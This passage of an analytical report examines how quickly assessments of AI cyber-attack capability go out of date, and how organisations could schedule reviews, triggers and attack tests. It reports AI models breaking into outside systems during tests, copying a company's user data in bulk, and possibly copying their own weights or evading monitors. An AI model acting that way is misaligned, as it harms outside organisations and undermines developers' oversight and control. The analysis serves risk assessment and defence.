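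| NCSC, 7 May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are "unlikely to 2027" | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, July 2026 | 14 months |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | The first model it treated as High in cybersecurity had not reached Critical | OpenAI rated Astra Critical, 1 September 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Its security measures "make model weight exfiltration difficult" | No public report of a theft, but Anthropic found gaps in its monitoring | Still stands after about 10 months |
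| AISI, April 2026 | Mythos Preview had not shown that it could attack well-defended systems | No published test has settled the question | Still stands after about 8 months |
| OpenAI, 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6's gains "do not necessarily collapse the bottlenecks" against hardened targets | OpenAI rated Astra Critical, 1 September 2026 | 54 days |
| Irregular, September 2026 | Astra had no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets" | Nothing public | Still stands after about 3 months |

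The judgements that events overtook seem to have lasted less and less time, from 20 months down to less than two. Some of that decline is built into the table, since a judgement from July 2026 could not have lasted 20 months by December. Adding up the time every judgement was in force gives a fairer comparison. The total is about 39 months for 2024 and 2025, when events overtook one judgement, and about 35 months for 2026, when they overtook three. That suggests faster ageing, but Astra accounts for two of the three, and with numbers this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

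Some entries are also debatable. People still chose GTG-1002's targets and approved its main steps, so a strict reader could say the campaign did rely on human expertise. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not working for a hacker, and they started with credentials that were already exposed. OpenAI's two judgements are still true of the models they described, and Astra made them outdated only as statements about what AI can do.

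The word "unlikely" in NCSC's forecasts is also a weaker claim than a hurried reader might think, because it means a chance of roughly 25% to 35% on the British government's yardstick for such wording. The Hugging Face break-in therefore doesn't show that the forecast was careless. But an assessor who cited the forecast to justify a hundredfold discount would have misused it, because "unlikely" supports only a three- or fourfold reduction.

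The 2024 forecast was reasonable when NCSC made it. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, AISI recalled in April 2026 that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks". NCSC had also assumed that AI would see no significant breakthrough within two years, and advised keeping that assumption under review. The two years ended in January 2026. Mythos Preview arrived in April, and *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, credits it and GPT-5.5 with "a step-change in cyber capabilities". The assumption held for about three months longer than the two years it covered, partly by luck.

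### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity more than two years later, and designated one as Critical only six or seven months after that.

On the night of 6 August, with a few days of test results on Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It told the public the next day. It then ran more benchmarks, had experts test the model, and announced the Critical rating 25 days later. An outside assessor who waited for the confirmed rating would have relied on the July judgement for 25 days after OpenAI had stopped doing so.

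The rating slowed OpenAI down but didn't stop Astra's release. The company restarted its large training run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. It also expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including work by defenders.

### The Five Eyes warning

Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a joint statement to business leaders on 22 June 2026, the heads of its members' cyber agencies warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years" (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026).

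The agencies gave no data for this warning, and the table only partly supports it, because two of the four judgements that events overtook had lasted more than a year. The warning fits 2026 better, since OpenAI's July judgement, published 17 days after the statement, lasted less than two months.

The agencies recommended five measures, which they acknowledged were not new:

1. Cut unnecessary access and outside connections, and isolate systems that don't need them.
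2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer receive updates.
4. Strengthen login checks and regularly review who has access.
5. Rehearse the response to a break-in, on the assumption that break-ins will happen.

They added that having controls is not enough, because leaders must be confident that the controls will work in a real incident.

These measures age at different rates. Disconnecting a machine closes a route to it, whatever model the attacker has, until somebody reconnects it. A rehearsed recovery limits the damage even if the attacker used a flaw nobody expected. Prompt updates become less valuable as attackers get better at finding unknown flaws. Two organisations might deserve the same discount today, but the one that relies on updates will need reassessing sooner.

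The statement doesn't tell organisations how often to recheck their assumptions. Neither does *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, one of the signatories. It came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and advised organisations to check that their security "remains fit for purpose".

### Anthropic's conditions for withdrawing a judgement

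Anthropic has listed findings that would cast doubt on its own assessment. An early version of this idea appeared in 2025, when Anthropic argued that its conclusion about two models also covered future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a table of 13 "load-bearing" claims that its assessment of sabotage by the company's models depends on. The table pairs each claim with at least one example of a finding that would undermine it unless further investigation resolved the doubt. For instance, the claim that staff can see what a model is doing would be in doubt if Anthropic used a new model in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of its behaviour.

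Some of the conditions were bound to be met quickly. One was a new model whose reasoning had improved at least as much as that of leading models did in three months of early 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about two months after the report, probably met this condition.

The claim about weight theft is that Anthropic's ordinary security measures make it difficult to copy model weights out of the company. Anthropic named two findings that would undermine it:

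- A model not substantially more capable than Claude Opus 4.6 turns out to be able to copy out weights, or other data of similar scale under similar protection.
- Anthropic discovers further weaknesses in its security that make undetected copying seem more feasible.

Elsewhere in the report, when Anthropic considered whether Opus 4.6 might copy itself to an outside server, it called the extra security around the weights a "weak mitigating factor". It relied more on monitoring, the model's apparent lack of motive, and the limited harm an escaped copy could do. It also expected attempts to fail visibly far more often than they succeeded, though this becomes less likely as models become more reliable.

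No public event clearly meets the theft condition. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test in January 2026, so it had the right level of capability, but nothing public suggests that it took anything comparable to a set of weights. Claude Opus 4.7 came closer when it copied a real company's user data in bulk. Anthropic hasn't published how much data the model copied or how well the company protected it, and few companies guard user data as closely as an AI developer guards its weights. Mythos 5 and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were probably too capable to count under this condition, although their break-ins matter for any assessment of newer models.

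The case that Anthropic has met the condition about weaknesses is stronger, because the company had missed four attacks that its own test models made on outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found the January attack only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The condition is about undetected copying, and a company that took seven months to notice a break-in has less reason to expect that it would notice a theft. The configuration error behind the attacks doesn't show that the weights had become easier to reach.

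It is up to Anthropic to decide whether those failures make a theft "seem more tractable", in the condition's words. The company reopened the assessment, and it raised its misalignment rating in August.

The January attack also happened before Anthropic published the table, so relevant evidence was already in the company's records, but nobody had looked for it. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage assessment that spring, METR (2026) took some reassurance from the model's first weeks of use without major incidents. The attack doesn't contradict that observation, because it happened in a test, not in ordinary use, but it does show how little an absence of known incidents can mean. A condition for withdrawing a judgement protects people only if someone checks whether it has been met.

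### Why conclusions based on limited ability expire first

In October, METR published its view of the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

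The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing.

A conclusion that rests on a model's limited ability does not last long, because developers are working to remove the limit. To see how much the reason for a conclusion matters, suppose that a model tries to cause a catastrophe and succeeds only if it is capable enough and the safeguards fail.

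| | Chance the model is capable enough | Chance the safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk with a much better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited ability keeps the risk low | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 25%, if the first figure rises to 50% |
| Safeguards keep the risk low | 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 1%, if the first figure rises to 100% |

Both cases start with the same risk, and an assessor would rate them the same. After one large improvement in the model, the risk is fifty times as high in the case where limited ability had kept it low, but only twice as high in the case where safeguards had kept it low.

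The illustration overstates the effectiveness of safeguards because it assumes that they work equally well against the better model, when more capable models may be better at evading monitors. Safeguards can also fail without any change in the model. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. A conclusion that rests on safeguards lasts longer only if someone keeps testing them.

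If a bank's risk is judged low because criminal gangs can't build exploits, one new open-weight model could make that estimate outdated. An estimate based on the bank's ability to stop and reverse false payments should hold for several generations of models, provided that intruders can't alter the records used to check those payments.

### Fixed review dates

The simplest way to date an assumption is to state when it must be reviewed. This requires little beyond the assessor's time, and anyone can check whether the review has happened. In February, Anthropic said it expected to publish a risk report every three to six months.

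The table of judgements gives a rough basis for choosing a review interval. Three judgements were overtaken in 35 months, or about 9% a month. At that rate, an assumption has a 25% chance of failing before the next review if reviews are quarterly, 43% if they are half-yearly and 68% if they are yearly. These figures are uncertain because the sample is small. The pace can also change after the interval is set, as AISI found when it revised its doubling time for cyber time horizons.

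A fixed date fails to account for events. An assessor on a quarterly schedule who adopted OpenAI's July judgement the day it appeared would have kept it for more than a month after the Critical rating.

Reviews also describe models as they were some time before publication. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, 30 days before it came out, and METR published its reviews of two sections 97 and 113 days after 15 July. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the models covered by the later review were roughly one doubling behind when it appeared. An assessor should therefore count the age of an assumption from the date of the evidence, which may be months before the publication date.

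If nobody does the review, the old estimate stays in the file in most organisations. A safer rule is that the discount for strong defences lapses on the review date unless somebody renews it, so a missed review makes the estimate more cautious.

### Triggers tied to test results

With a trigger, the assessor reopens an assumption when a particular result appears, such as a model passing a test that no earlier model had passed. This can happen much sooner than a scheduled review, as it did when OpenAI responded to Astra's results. However, somebody has to test every important new model, and the organisation has to be willing to stop work when a result comes in.

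A trigger is useful only while its test is hard enough to separate one model from the next. Once models pass the test, the trigger can't warn of further advances. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

People can also disagree about whether a trigger has been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily settle such a disagreement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should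 be transparent* (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. The same is true of a trigger that refers to "hardened" targets without defining the term.

The company under assessment may also be able to change the trigger. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Either change may have been an improvement, but an assessor who relied on the old wording would need to notice it.

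A trigger based on real attacks avoids some of these problems, but it comes only after there are victims. In 2024, for example, the NCSC suggested that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would show that hackers had learned to use AI effectively.

Public test results also lag because developers have models they haven't released. Anthropic's August report covered an internal model, known only as Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, and a developer uses a model for three months before outsiders test it, the best model in existence can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as public results suggest. Most criminals can't use such a model, so a bank assessing ordinary crime may be able to ignore this delay. But one of the models that attacked outsiders during Anthropic's tests was an internal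 research model, and a state may have models that no outsider has tested.

### Repeated attacks on the target

Reviews and triggers mostly track changes in attackers. Attack tests measure the target directly, so they can also reveal that somebody has reconnected an isolated machine or that a fix was incomplete.

These tests are also the most expensive option. The attack phase of a European bank test takes at least twelve weeks, and METR (2026) spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the company's monitoring. Tests that use AI models can also harm outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI used to leave internet access on by default for its cyber tests but no longer does.

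Test results also age. An assumption with a 9% chance of failing each month has a 97% chance of failing during the three years between a bank's tests. Repeating the whole exercise every quarter would be impractical. Whenever a better model becomes available, a bank could instead rerun the parts that models can do cheaply, such as searching its systems for configuration mistakes. It could keep the full exercise for larger changes.

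Testers may not have the best model. If they can use only public models, their failed attack is weak evidence that an attacker with a stronger model would also fail.

### Matching the method to the attacker

For most important targets, it makes sense to combine the three methods. A review on a fixed date catches changes that the triggers miss, and the owner can use a trigger to decide when a new attack test is worth the money. The right trigger depends on which attacker the assessment covers.

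A bank might discount the threat from criminal gangs because it assumes they can't build exploits for well-maintained software. It could tie that assumption to what open-weight models can do, and reopen its estimate when one first completes an ExploitBench exploit, or after three months if none has. Kimi K3 failed to complete one in July. The bank would also have to watch for changes in what gangs can do with closed models, for instance if someone steals the weights or finds a reliable way around the safeguards.

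No public score can serve that purpose in an estimate of the threat from a state. The bank would need an early review date and an attack test in which the testers start with some of the access they might have gained with a better model.
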